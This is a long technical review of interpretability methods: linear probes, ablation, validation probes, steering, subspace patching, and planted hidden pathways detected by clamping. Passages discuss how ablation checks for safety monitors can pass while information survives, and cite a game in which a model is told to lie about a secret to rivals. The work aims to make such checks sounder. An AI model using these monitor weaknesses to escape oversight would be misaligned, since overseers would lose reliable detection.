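Suppose two entries average zero, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.01, and the fitted weights are 1 and 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviations gives converted weights of 0.1 and 10. For the activation (10, 0.01), the first entry contributes 1 to the score and the second contributes 0.1. Ablating the converted direction changes the activation to about (9.999, −0.1). The first entry has hardly changed, but the second is now ten standard deviations from its mean, and its contribution cancels the first entry's in the old probe's score. A refitted probe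 can still read the first entry.

Jiang checks for this by comparing the variance along the probe's direction with the variance along random directions. For most probes, the variance was tens of times higher along the probe's direction. For the pretrained Mamba on Parity, the ratio averaged 1.0, so the 0.02% drop doesn't show whether the model used parity. Jiang does not interpret single-direction ablations when the ratio is below 3.

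Researchers can also mistakenly probe one tensor (array of activations) and edit another. A Mamba layer returns its output separately from the incoming residual stream, and the two must be added to get the outgoing stream. A researcher who saves only the incoming stream gets activations from one layer too early. The resulting error was 31% of the stream's length in the middle of the network and over 90% at either end. In Pythia, the standard software returns the last layer's activations after a final normalisation, but an ablation edits them before it.

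Neither mistake produces an error message. An earlier analysis had suggested that removing one direction did little harm to the pretrained Mamba's performance on Dyck at any layer. When Jiang probed and edited the same tensor, removing one direction at layer 19 reduced the model's relative accuracy by 46%.

### When the refitted probe is the problem

A refitted probe may learn a different property than the original probe did. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game in which a model has a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the truth and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn either.

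Jayabahu varied the instructions given to Llama-3.1-8B without altering any activations directly. Under one set of instructions, a refitted probe and one fitted under the original instructions both classified new conversations with allies perfectly. In conversations with rivals, the refitted probe's AUROC for the truth was 0.080, while the original probe's was 0.986. The activations therefore still contained the truth, despite the refitted probe's low score. After an ablation, a refit needs training examples in which the property and its likely substitutes disagree.

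### Ablation as a check on safety monitors

Some developers of safety monitors want a probe's direction to detect a behaviour, steer it, and pass an ablation test. In one version of this necessity check, they remove the direction at every token and require the rate of the behaviour to fall, with a confidence interval for the change that excludes zero. This is a sensible test for a developer who wants to suppress the behaviour, but a direction can pass it even if the information is still present.

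Failing the ablation check is harder to interpret than passing it. A difference of means may mix the behaviour with something that accompanied it in the training data, such as a formal style. Suppose the behaviour accounts for 1 unit of the difference and style for 10, giving the direction (1, 10). On new prompts where only the behaviour differs, the difference is (1, 0), and ablation leaves 99% of the behaviour's component. The check tries to correct for this by refitting the direction after removing the largest source of variation within each class. If ablating the second direction also fails to suppress the behaviour, ablating another direction at the same layer still might, and the model may still depend on the property.

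## Can a second, independently trained probe certify an intervention?

A probe that guided an intervention can't also be used to evaluate it, because the researcher chose the intervention to move that probe's score. A refitted probe avoids this problem, but it shows only whether a property is still readable, not whether, for example, the network now treats a singular subject as plural. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed evaluating interventions with a validation probe, trained on different natural activations from those used to train the probe that guides the intervention.

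### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

A validation probe gives a probability for each value of a property, such as singular and plural for grammatical number. Canby and colleagues interpret each probability as the degree to which the activation encodes that value. They compare two sets of probabilities by total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding probabilities.

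Completeness measures whether the target property changed as intended. For a counterfactual intervention, which replaces one value with another,

completeness = 1 − TV(probabilities after, goal)

The goal puts all the probability on the new value, so completeness is simply the probability that the probe gives to that value. When the intervention aims to remove the property instead, the goal is equal probability for all k values, and

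completeness = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) × TV(probabilities after, goal)

With two values, a probability of 0.5 has a completeness of 1, and a probability of 0.9 has a completeness of 0.2.

Selectivity measures how little another property changed:

selectivity = 1 − TV(probabilities after, probabilities before)/m

where m is the largest distance those probabilities could have moved from their starting values. Reliability is the harmonic mean of average completeness C and average selectivity S:

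reliability = 2CS/(C + S)

Suppose a researcher edits an activation to make a singular subject plural, and the validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. A second validation probe reads the number of a nearby noun, and its probability of "plural" falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The distance is 0.2 and m is 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. If these were also the averages, reliability would be 2 × 0.9 × 0.75/(0.9 + 0.75) ≈ 0.82.

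### Six interventions on subject–verb agreement

Canby and colleagues first applied the framework to BERT. In a sentence such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the missing verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". They edited the activation at the blank to change or remove the subject's number, and measured selectivity on the nearby noun's number. They trained the validation probes on 40% of their Wikipedia sentences and the probes that guided interventions on another 40%, and used the remaining 20% for testing. In the final layer, the validation probes identified the subject's number with 97.3% accuracy and the nearby noun's with 94.4%.

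Two of the six methods remove information. INLP repeatedly fits linear probes and removes their directions, while RLACE searches for a small subspace whose removal most hinders a linear classifier. AlterRep uses INLP's directions to push the activation to the desired side of each probe's boundary. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack follow the gradient of a small nonlinear probe (an MLP) towards the new value and limit how much any entry of the activation can change.

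Each method has a strength setting. The table shows reliability in the final layer at the setting that scored best, including later results for GPT-2 and the Pythia models:

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.464 | 0.106 | 0.739 | 0.841 | 0.751 |
| RLACE | 0.429 | 0.495 | 0.627 | – | – |
| AlterRep | 0.835 | 0.427 | 0.717 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
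| FGSM | 0.552 | 0.958 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| PGD | 0.509 | 0.980 | 0.943 | – | – |
| AutoAttack | 0.514 | 0.970 | 0.938 | – | – |

On BERT, AlterRep had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72, so its reliability, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.83. INLP's selectivity was similar, at 0.78, but its completeness was only 0.33, so its reliability was 0.46.

For comparison, suppose an intervention wipes an activation so thoroughly that both validation probes return 0.5. Scored as a removal method, it has a completeness of 1. Even if the probe for the nearby noun was certain beforehand, selectivity is still 0.5, so reliability is 0.67, which is higher than five of the six scores on BERT.

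The most reliable method on BERT also depended on the layer, with the gradient methods ahead in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep ahead in layers 10 to 12. In the other models, the gradient methods beat the linear ones at every layer. Canby and colleagues concluded in the version published in 2025 that nonlinear interventions are "almost always more reliable". They suggest that middle layers may encode number nonlinearly, while the last layer must make it linearly readable for the output. GPT-2 doesn't fit this explanation well, because INLP and AlterRep became much less reliable in its final layer.

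### The objection from unfamiliar activations

Validation probes learn only from natural activations. If an intervention pushes an activation off-distribution, low completeness may mean that the intervention failed or that the probe extrapolates badly.

The truth probe in the first section had weights (0.6, 0.8) and an offset of −2.3. Removing its direction gives every statement a score of −2.3 and a probability of 0.09. If a validation probe learned the same weights and offset, completeness would be only 0.18, even though the probe could no longer distinguish any two statements. Adding back the average value of 2.3 along that direction would give every statement a probability of 0.5 and raise completeness to 1. Both versions of the ablation remove the same information, so a refitted probe would do equally well on either. INLP's completeness of 0.33 on BERT could therefore partly reflect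 where it placed the activations, rather than how much information survived.

Canby and colleagues discussed this distribution shift in a February 2025 preprint. They argued that no input has its grammatical number "nullified", so an activation without number has no natural counterpart. A counterfactual activation does have one, since "the boys with the keys" is an ordinary phrase. This is a good reason to distrust low scores for removal methods more than high scores for counterfactual ones. The claim that no input lacks number is slightly too strong, because "the sheep" leaves the number open, and activations from such phrases might be a fairer comparison for removal.

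The second half has a larger gap, because the edited activation may be far from its natural counterpart even when one exists. In the earlier example of a curved representation, steering produced (3, 1), while the natural activation was (3, 9). A validation probe that reads only the first entry would score this edit as perfect. To use the counterpart as evidence, a researcher would have to run the plural sentence and compare its activation with the edited one.

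Canby and colleagues also defend their decision not to train validation probes on altered activations, because the model under study wasn't trained on them either and a refitted probe might learn to recover information that the model's fixed later layers can't use. That is a fair objection to using refitted probes to test what the model uses. But even if neither the probe nor the model was trained on such activations, they may make different errors on them. In the (y, y) example, suppose the validation probe reads only the first entry and later layers read only the second. Ablating the first entry would then make the probe's output indicate complete removal, while the model's answers stay the same.

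### Do other measurements settle the matter?

The main results used MLP validation probes, which might favour interventions guided by MLPs. To check this, Canby and colleagues repeated the experiment on BERT and Pythia-160M with linear validation probes. The methods ranked in much the same order, although AlterRep's lead in BERT's last layers shrank, so the validation probe's architecture probably doesn't explain the ranking. But both kinds of probe learn from the same natural activations and labels, so they can extrapolate to the same wrong answer.

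Task accuracy is more informative. Canby and colleagues fed the edited final-layer activations into BERT's prediction head, the part that chooses the missing word. Without edits, BERT gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect form 98.6% of the time. More complete interventions lowered this accuracy more, and the counterfactual methods reduced it to nearly zero.

General damage to the model would not easily make nearly every answer wrong. About 70% of the test subjects were singular, so a broken model that always chose the singular verb would still be right about 70% of the time. To be wrong nearly every time, the model must consistently choose the verb form that fits the new grammatical number. The prediction head therefore responded to these edits much as it would to a real change in number.

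That evidence comes from the model's output, however, so it would be just as good without a validation probe. Completeness correlates with lost accuracy, which makes it a useful rough guide across methods and strengths. It can't certify a particular intervention, especially at an earlier layer, where Canby and colleagues did not measure accuracy and acknowledge that the results might differ. Lost accuracy doesn't track reliability perfectly either. In Pythia-160M, the gradient methods reduced accuracy most at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where selectivity had already fallen.

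### Errors that both probes share

Training the validation probe on separate data protects against sampling error. A probe can learn a large weight from noise alone along a direction in which natural activations barely vary, but the second probe will have fit unrelated noise. An intervention that exploits the first probe's error will then move the second probe's score up or down by chance.

But if the classes really differ slightly along such a direction, both probes will learn a similar large weight. Pushing an activation along that direction can then raise both scores sharply, even if the result resembles neither class. More training data would bring the two scores closer together without making either more meaningful.

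Gradient-guided interventions are a hard case because they select for such directions. A linear probe's gradient is its weight vector, which was (2, 20) in the earlier example with one major and one minor direction. Following it moves the activation ten times as far along the minor direction as along the major one, which mainly separates the classes.

FGSM changes each entry by at most a fixed amount, ε, but chooses every sign to push the score the same way. Suppose a linear probe reads BERT's 768 entries with weights of 0.05 or −0.05, and ε is 0.1. The score changes by 768 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.84, enough to raise a probability from 0.13 to 0.87. With random signs, the score would typically change by only 0.14. A validation probe with similar weights will also show a large change, whether or not the edit has a large effect on the later layers. The gradient methods' reliability of over 0.9 in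 GPT-2 and Pythia could therefore come from accurate edits, a weakness common to both probes, or both.

Two probes can also rely on the same correlated property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even when the target property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. The proof concerns max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary on separable data if training continues long enough.

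Suppose an activation's first entry represents profession and its second represents gender. One gender has the training activations (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and the other has (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The second entry alone separates the genders perfectly, with the nearest examples at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Giving both entries equal weight increases the minimum distance to 1.41, because the profession and gender entries have the same sign in the two examples nearest the original boundary. The max-margin probe for gender therefore also uses profession.

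Removing that probe's direction can damage a network that never used gender. Suppose two people with the same profession have activations (1, 2) and (1, −2). The ablation changes these to (−0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −1.5). A classifier that reads only the first entry assigned both people the same profession before the ablation, but now assigns them different ones.

Kumar and colleagues found such damage in trained classifiers too. They trained text classifiers on examples that all had the same value of an unwanted concept, so the classifiers had no reason to use it and INLP should not have changed their accuracy. In a synthetic task, INLP eventually reduced accuracy to chance at every level of correlation between concept and task in its training data. In a contradiction-detection task with negation words as the concept, it did so whenever concept and task were correlated. Someone using amnesic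 probing would have wrongly concluded that these classifiers used the concept. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any removal method based on probes will fail in similar ways.

Canby and colleagues guard against this by training validation probes on a subset of sentences in which the subject's number is independent of the nearby noun's. They leave the two correlated in the training data for the probes that guide interventions, so that selectivity can reveal any harm the correlation causes.

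*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) provides evidence that independence in the training data helps. One experiment trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B to detect whether a restaurant review was positive about the service, using reviews in which opinions of service and food usually agreed. Edits that changed only the opinion of the food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between positive and negative service, even among probes with statistically equivalent accuracy. A validation probe trained on another sample of the same reviews would probably share this fault, because the fault comes mainly from the correlation between the two opinions.

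When Klein trained on data in which the two properties were independent, the average shift among the most accurate probes fell to between 2% and 28% in this case. It was at most 8% in either direction in the three other settings, which covered occupation and gender, and sentiment with two features of wording. Making the properties independent therefore helps, but a researcher can do it only for properties someone has thought of and labelled. Klein also edited the text and left the activations natural, so these results do not show how the improved probes behave after steering or ablation.

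### Following the model's output instead of a probe

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, avoid guiding the intervention with a probe at all. Their method, HDMI, follows the gradient of the model's own preference between two next words. To change a subject from singular to plural, it increases

margin = logit of "are" − logit of "is"

where a logit is a word's score before the model converts scores to probabilities. Increasing only the logit of "are" would be less effective, because the logit of "is" might rise too. In a test on Llama-3-8B, it reduced completeness from 0.94 to 0.74.

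They ran their experiments in the final layer, where the gradient at every step is d, the difference between the two words' output vectors. They took 30 steps of size 1, which amounts to steering by 30d and raises the margin by 30 times the squared length of d. The change in the model's preference therefore follows from arithmetic, as did the rise in a probe's score in the third section. If d has length 1, the odds of "are" over "is" grow by a factor of about ten trillion.

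Khorasani and colleagues used the same corpus of agreement sentences as Canby and colleagues, with a larger and a smaller model:

| Method | Llama-3-8B completeness | Llama-3-8B selectivity | Llama-3-8B reliability | Pythia-70M completeness | Pythia-70M selectivity | Pythia-70M reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
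| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Elsewhere the paper gives PGD's reliability on Pythia-70M as 0.47, with the same completeness and selectivity as for Llama, which is probably a copying error.

HDMI's advantage may be partly due to weak baselines. Canby and colleagues tried 29 strengths for FGSM between 0.005 and 5, and it scored over 0.9 on all three Pythia models. Khorasani and colleagues list only three strengths, 0.5, 1 and 10, and even the smallest may be too strong.

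They also tested HDMI on CausalGym, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical property. HDMI had the best or joint-best reliability in most of these tasks, but some of the selectivity scores mean little. In four tasks, every method had a selectivity of exactly 1 on both models. The interventions were supposed to preserve the type of the last preposition before the verb. If no sentence in a task contained a preposition, the probe could have learned to answer "none" every time, and no intervention would have appeared to change the preposition type.

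HDMI answers the part of the objection about gradients. It doesn't search for a probe's weaknesses, so a high completeness score is better evidence for HDMI than the same score would be for FGSM. But the validation probes still learn only from natural activations, and completeness, selectivity and reliability don't measure how far a push of 30d moves an activation from natural ones. Khorasani and colleagues judge the edits only by validation probes and don't use the model's output as a separate test. At the final layer, the output couldn't serve as a separate test anyway, because HDMI raises the margin by construction.

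## If behaviour changes as predicted, does it matter that the activation was unnatural?

If steering towards truth raises a probe's score and also makes the network answer TRUE, the behaviour supports the probe's reading of the altered activation, but it doesn't show that the network reached its answer in the normal way. The later layers receive the same unnatural activation as the probe, and they may produce the predicted answer through a computation they never perform on real inputs. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how the network normally decides, though little to someone who only wants it to answer TRUE.

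### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call an activation's departure from the natural distribution harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and pernicious if it switches on a hidden pathway. A hidden pathway is any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural activations but affects the output after an intervention.

The clearest cases of harmless shifts are vectors in the null space of the next weight matrix W, meaning vectors v for which Wv = 0. Adding such a vector to an activation h changes nothing downstream, because W(h + v) = Wh. Suppose the rest of the network depends only on the sum of an activation's two entries. Adding (5, −5) may take the activation far from any natural one, but it doesn't change the sum or the network's answer. It would change the score of a probe that uses only the first entry by 5 times the probe's weight, so a shift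 that is harmless to the network can badly distort a probe's score.

A change to an activation may also have no effect because later layers use only part of the information in it. Suppose natural activations include (2, 1) and (10, 5), and later layers respond to the sign of the second entry but not its size. Patching the second entry of (2, 1) into (10, 5) gives (10, 1). No input produces this activation, but its second entry is still positive, so the output doesn't change.

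Whether a shift does harm depends on what the researcher is claiming. Adding (5, −5) leaves the sum of the two entries unchanged, so it does not affect a claim about what the network computes from that sum, but it would spoil a measurement of how much each entry contributes to it. A researcher may even deliberately push an activation along a direction thought to have no effect on the network, to test whether that is true.

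### A right answer through the wrong unit

Grant and colleagues illustrate a hidden pathway with an activation of four entries, (a, b, c, d), that feeds three ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network adds the three outputs and answers A if the total is positive. Each class has two natural activations. The A activations average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the B activations average (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the steering vector from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

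| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) steered to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) steered to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering makes the network output A for both B activations. It does this through unit 1 for (0, 0, 1, 1) and through unit 3 for (0, 0, 1, 0). Unit 1 also responds to a natural A activation, but unit 3 is inactive on all four natural activations.

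A difference-of-means probe would not reveal the problem. With the steering vector as its weights, it scores both natural A activations 0.5 and the natural B activations 0 and −0.5, so the boundary halfway between the class averages is 0.125. After steering, (0, 0, 1, 0) scores 0.75 and (0, 0, 1, 1) scores 0.25. The probe therefore classifies both as A, which matches the behaviour, and it gives the higher score to the activation that relies on the silent unit.

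Grant and colleagues suggest moving the steered activation to the nearest point on the line between the two natural A activations. For (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units output 0 and the answer is no longer A. They take this as confirmation that the unnatural part of the activation caused the success. But (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) moves to the same point and also stops producing A, even though its original success came from an ordinary unit. The projection doesn't distinguish the two successes, because the point halfway between the two A activations doesn't produce A in this network.

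A hidden pathway can also cause an error later, in a different context. Suppose we extend the example with a third class, C, whose score is unit 3 + v − 1, where v comes from the context. Class A's score is unit 1 + unit 2 + half of unit 3, and class B's is always 0.25. The steered activation (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) gives A and B the same score, 0.25, and the network settles the tie in favour of A, the intended answer. But once v exceeds 0.75, the network answers C. Natural activations lead to C only when v exceeds 1.25. A test in which v stayed low would have missed this error, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test every context.

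### Does subspace patching create an illusion?

Patching along a direction changes the output only if the two runs differ along that direction and later layers respond to it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a direction can get these two properties from unrelated parts. One part, called disconnected, differs between the runs but has no effect on later layers. The other, called dormant, hardly varies on natural inputs, though later layers would respond if it did. Patching along their sum uses the difference in the disconnected part to activate the dormant one.

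Their smallest example turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third. This output equals x because the second entry is 0. The first entry is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. For x = 1 and x = 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching from the x = 5 run into the x = 1 run along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as predicted, even though the entry that normally carries the signal is still 1.

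They then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that the output of some attention heads encodes whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this information to copy the other name. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for this information, then patched along it between sentences with the names in opposite orders. They measured how much the patch reduced the gap between the two names' logits. A reduction above 100% means that, on average, the wrong name ended up with the higher logit.

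| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, patching the direction works with or without its disconnected part, and patching the whole activation also works. (No direction there is disconnected from every later layer, so the table counts a direction as disconnected if the three main copying heads do not read it.) In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. Replacing the whole MLP activation with a natural one slightly strengthened the original answer.

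Makelov and colleagues' best argument is that such directions arise easily. The MLP's 3,072 neurons feed an output of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation are disconnected. Natural activations vary in those dimensions, and some other direction will always push the output the right way. They therefore expect to find such a direction in every MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. They found one even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. These layers probably don't all take part in the task, since most studies find that only a few components matter for any one task.

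*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to the word "illusion". A network spreads information over many neurons, and some of that information can lie in directions that the next layer ignores. Even a good direction will therefore usually have a disconnected part. On this view, if removing that part weakens the effect, this is a fact about the geometry of the representation, and interpretability methods should be able to find such facts.

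Wu and colleagues support this with the three-entry network. The direction (0, 0, 1), which carries the signal, splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the right direction. The output falls short only because the remainder is shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to unit length restores the full 5, but the same procedure also gives 5 for the illusory direction, because a network with one output responds to only one direction. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and the right one 20%. Either way, the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. This supports Wu and colleagues on the toy example but is little evidence about GPT-2, whose MLP has 768 outputs.

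They also object to the experiments. Patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a model could lose half its logit gap when its probability for the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. The actual change was much larger. GPT-2's average gap of 3.5 means odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, and cutting the gap by 46.7% lowers the odds to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, since three like it would reverse the answer.

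Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues made GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Makelov's team learned a direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. With so many dimensions available, finding a direction that swaps one answer for another shows very little. Atticus Geiger, who helped write the reply, is also an author of the conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). That version attributes the problem to "naïve approaches" to subspace interventions and reports that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

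The two groups agree on most of the facts. Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 small and changed about 70% of answers from the residual stream and 4% from the MLP. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two signals that normally cancel, and that patching along one direction separates them. An example from Grant and colleagues shows what this would mean. A network computes

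y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and answers according to the sign of y. On natural inputs h₁ always equals h₂. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Patching only h₂ from the latter into the former produces (1, 3, 1, 1), and y becomes −1, as predicted. We can say that h₂ carries a real signal which h₁ cancels, or that the pair plays no part. On either description, the answers to the two natural inputs differ because of h₃ and h₄, which the patch did not touch. So Makelov and colleagues' warning stands for anyone who wants to know what determines the network's answers on real inputs, whatever we call the effect.

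### Planting hidden pathways in real models

In a real network, nobody knows which successful interventions worked for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got round this by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

ReLU(u·x − t)

where x is the input to a later MLP, u is a chosen direction, and the threshold t is slightly above the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit therefore outputs 0 on all of these prompts, and the model's behaviour on them doesn't change. An intervention that pushes x past the threshold switches the unit on. Half of the units favour a particular answer, and the other half push in random directions.

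The pathways came in four kinds. "Silent" pathways are new units that write straight to the output. "Hijack" pathways drive one existing neuron, and "distributed" pathways drive 64. All three make at least one unit behave in a way it never does naturally. "In-range" pathways spread their effect over 128 existing neurons and keep each one within its natural range, so only the combination is unusual.

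Liu and Chen used two tasks. In one, the model chooses "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and in the other it chooses "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that". They ran 1,405,500 interventions on the residual stream, using whole-activation patching, steering along differences of means, and several versions of DAS. To find out why each successful intervention worked, they switched off the planted pathways. If the answer flipped back, they counted the intervention as a wrong-mechanism success.

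They then tested whether various measures could pick out these cases among all the successful interventions. The table gives the range of AUROC across models and tasks, with silent, hijack and distributed pathways grouped as "visible":

| Measure | Visible pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
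| Effect of the unnatural part on other activations | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping later neurons to natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping after projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the "he" or "she" task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance from a locally fitted plane both had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46 in every model. Chance is 0.5, so the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking push change the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger push.

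This is partly a result of the design, which sets the thresholds just beyond the natural range and gives each pathway a strong effect once it is on. Hidden pathways in real networks might need larger pushes, and distance would then be a better indicator. But the experiment shows that a small displacement doesn't guarantee that the network used its normal mechanism. A probe at the altered site has the same limitation, since it doesn't measure what later layers do either.

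The third measure in the table comes from Grant and colleagues. It takes the part of the altered activation that lies outside a plane fitted to nearby natural activations, adds that part to other natural activations, and records the largest change in output. It worked moderately well for visible pathways but was mostly worse than chance for in-range ones.

### The clamping test

Liu and Chen's own test looks at the later layers:

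1. Run natural prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron in runs that give each answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end.
2. Repeat the intervention, forcing every neuron to stay within its range for the answer the intervention produced.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears, and divide by the median preference in natural runs.

Suppose natural runs typically favour their answer by 4 logits. An intervention makes the model favour "are" by 3, but with the neurons clamped it favours "is" by 1. Clamping reduced the preference for "are" by 4 logits, so the score is 1.

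The ReLU example shows why clamping can work where projection fails. Unit 3 is always 0 in natural A runs, so clamping resets it from 0.5 to 0, and the steered activation (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) no longer produces its answer. Unit 1 reaches 0.25 in a natural A run, so clamping doesn't change (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5). Clamping also doesn't flag harmless shifts in the null space, since these don't affect later neurons. In a small artificial network, Liu and Chen set each measure's threshold to catch 90% of pernicious cases. The distance measures then wrongly flagged 93% to 100% of harmless null-space shifts, while clamping flagged none.

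For visible pathways in the language models, clamping had an AUROC between 0.82 and 1.00. Some of this accuracy is built into the test. A silent unit's natural range is just 0, so clamping switches it off, and Liu and Chen used almost the same operation to label the successes. They call the visible pathways a sanity check for this reason.

In-range pathways are the more informative case, and clamping did poorly on them, with an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models, because each neuron's value is ordinary and there is little to clamp. The activation (10, 1) in the earlier example is unnatural in the same way: 10 and 1 are each common but never occur together. Liu and Chen tried to catch such combinations by first projecting each later layer's activation onto a plane fitted to its 30 nearest natural neighbours. This raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 for both Pythia models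 and for Qwen on "is" or "are". For "he" or "she" it was only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2.

Single results from this benchmark can be unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and the AUROC for clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76. The averages over many configurations and random seeds are more reliable.

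### Why optimised interventions find hidden pathways

The usual training objective for DAS rewards only the predicted answers, so it doesn't favour the network's normal route. If a hidden pathway changes the output more for the same amount of movement, following the gradient leads towards it. A silent unit has no gradient until a patch switches it on, but a search over thousands of patches is likely to include one that does.

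When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with visible pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on "he" or "she" got more than half of their margin from those pathways. On "is" or "are", the share was 0.2% to 7% in GPT-2, where the natural signal was strong, but 47% to 76% in Qwen. Pushing activations too far can have a similar effect, even along directions that could not have been chosen to exploit the pathways. When Liu and Chen took DAS directions learned on the unmodified models and applied up to four times the normal change along them, 31% to 77% of the "he" or "she" successes depended mainly on visible pathways.

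They also ran a restricted version of DAS that could not use the direction learned on the unmodified model or the 32 directions of greatest variance at the site. If these contain the model's real signal, the search should fail. On "he" or "she" with visible pathways, it still succeeded in about 8% to 26% of cases, and 76% to 100% of those successes came mainly from the planted pathways. Anyone judging the direction by its success rate would have concluded that it carried some of the model's own information about gender.

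Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because at a given position every earlier component's output passes through it. The residual stream has few directions that later layers ignore entirely, so searching there helps avoid them. It doesn't prevent a push from activating something new in later layers, and all of Liu and Chen's interventions were in the residual stream.

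Changing the training objective helped more. On GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a penalty for moving later MLP activations away from the directions in which they vary naturally when the model gives the target answer. (Grant and colleagues' counterfactual latent loss instead penalises distance at the patched site.) For visible pathways on "he" or "she", the share of DAS successes that depended mainly on the pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so DAS had found the model's own route once the shortcut was penalised.

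The penalty lowered restricted DAS's success rate, in one case from 66% to 17%, but 92% to 100% of the remaining successes still came mainly from planted pathways. When a search can't reach the real signal, a penalty can make a wrong answer harder to find without leading to a correct one.

### How common is this in unmodified models?

Planted pathways show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Liu and Chen therefore ran the clamping test on the same four models without planted pathways. They flagged a success when clamping removed more than a typical natural preference. They flagged at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task, and none in Qwen, for whole-activation patching, mean-difference steering and ordinary DAS.

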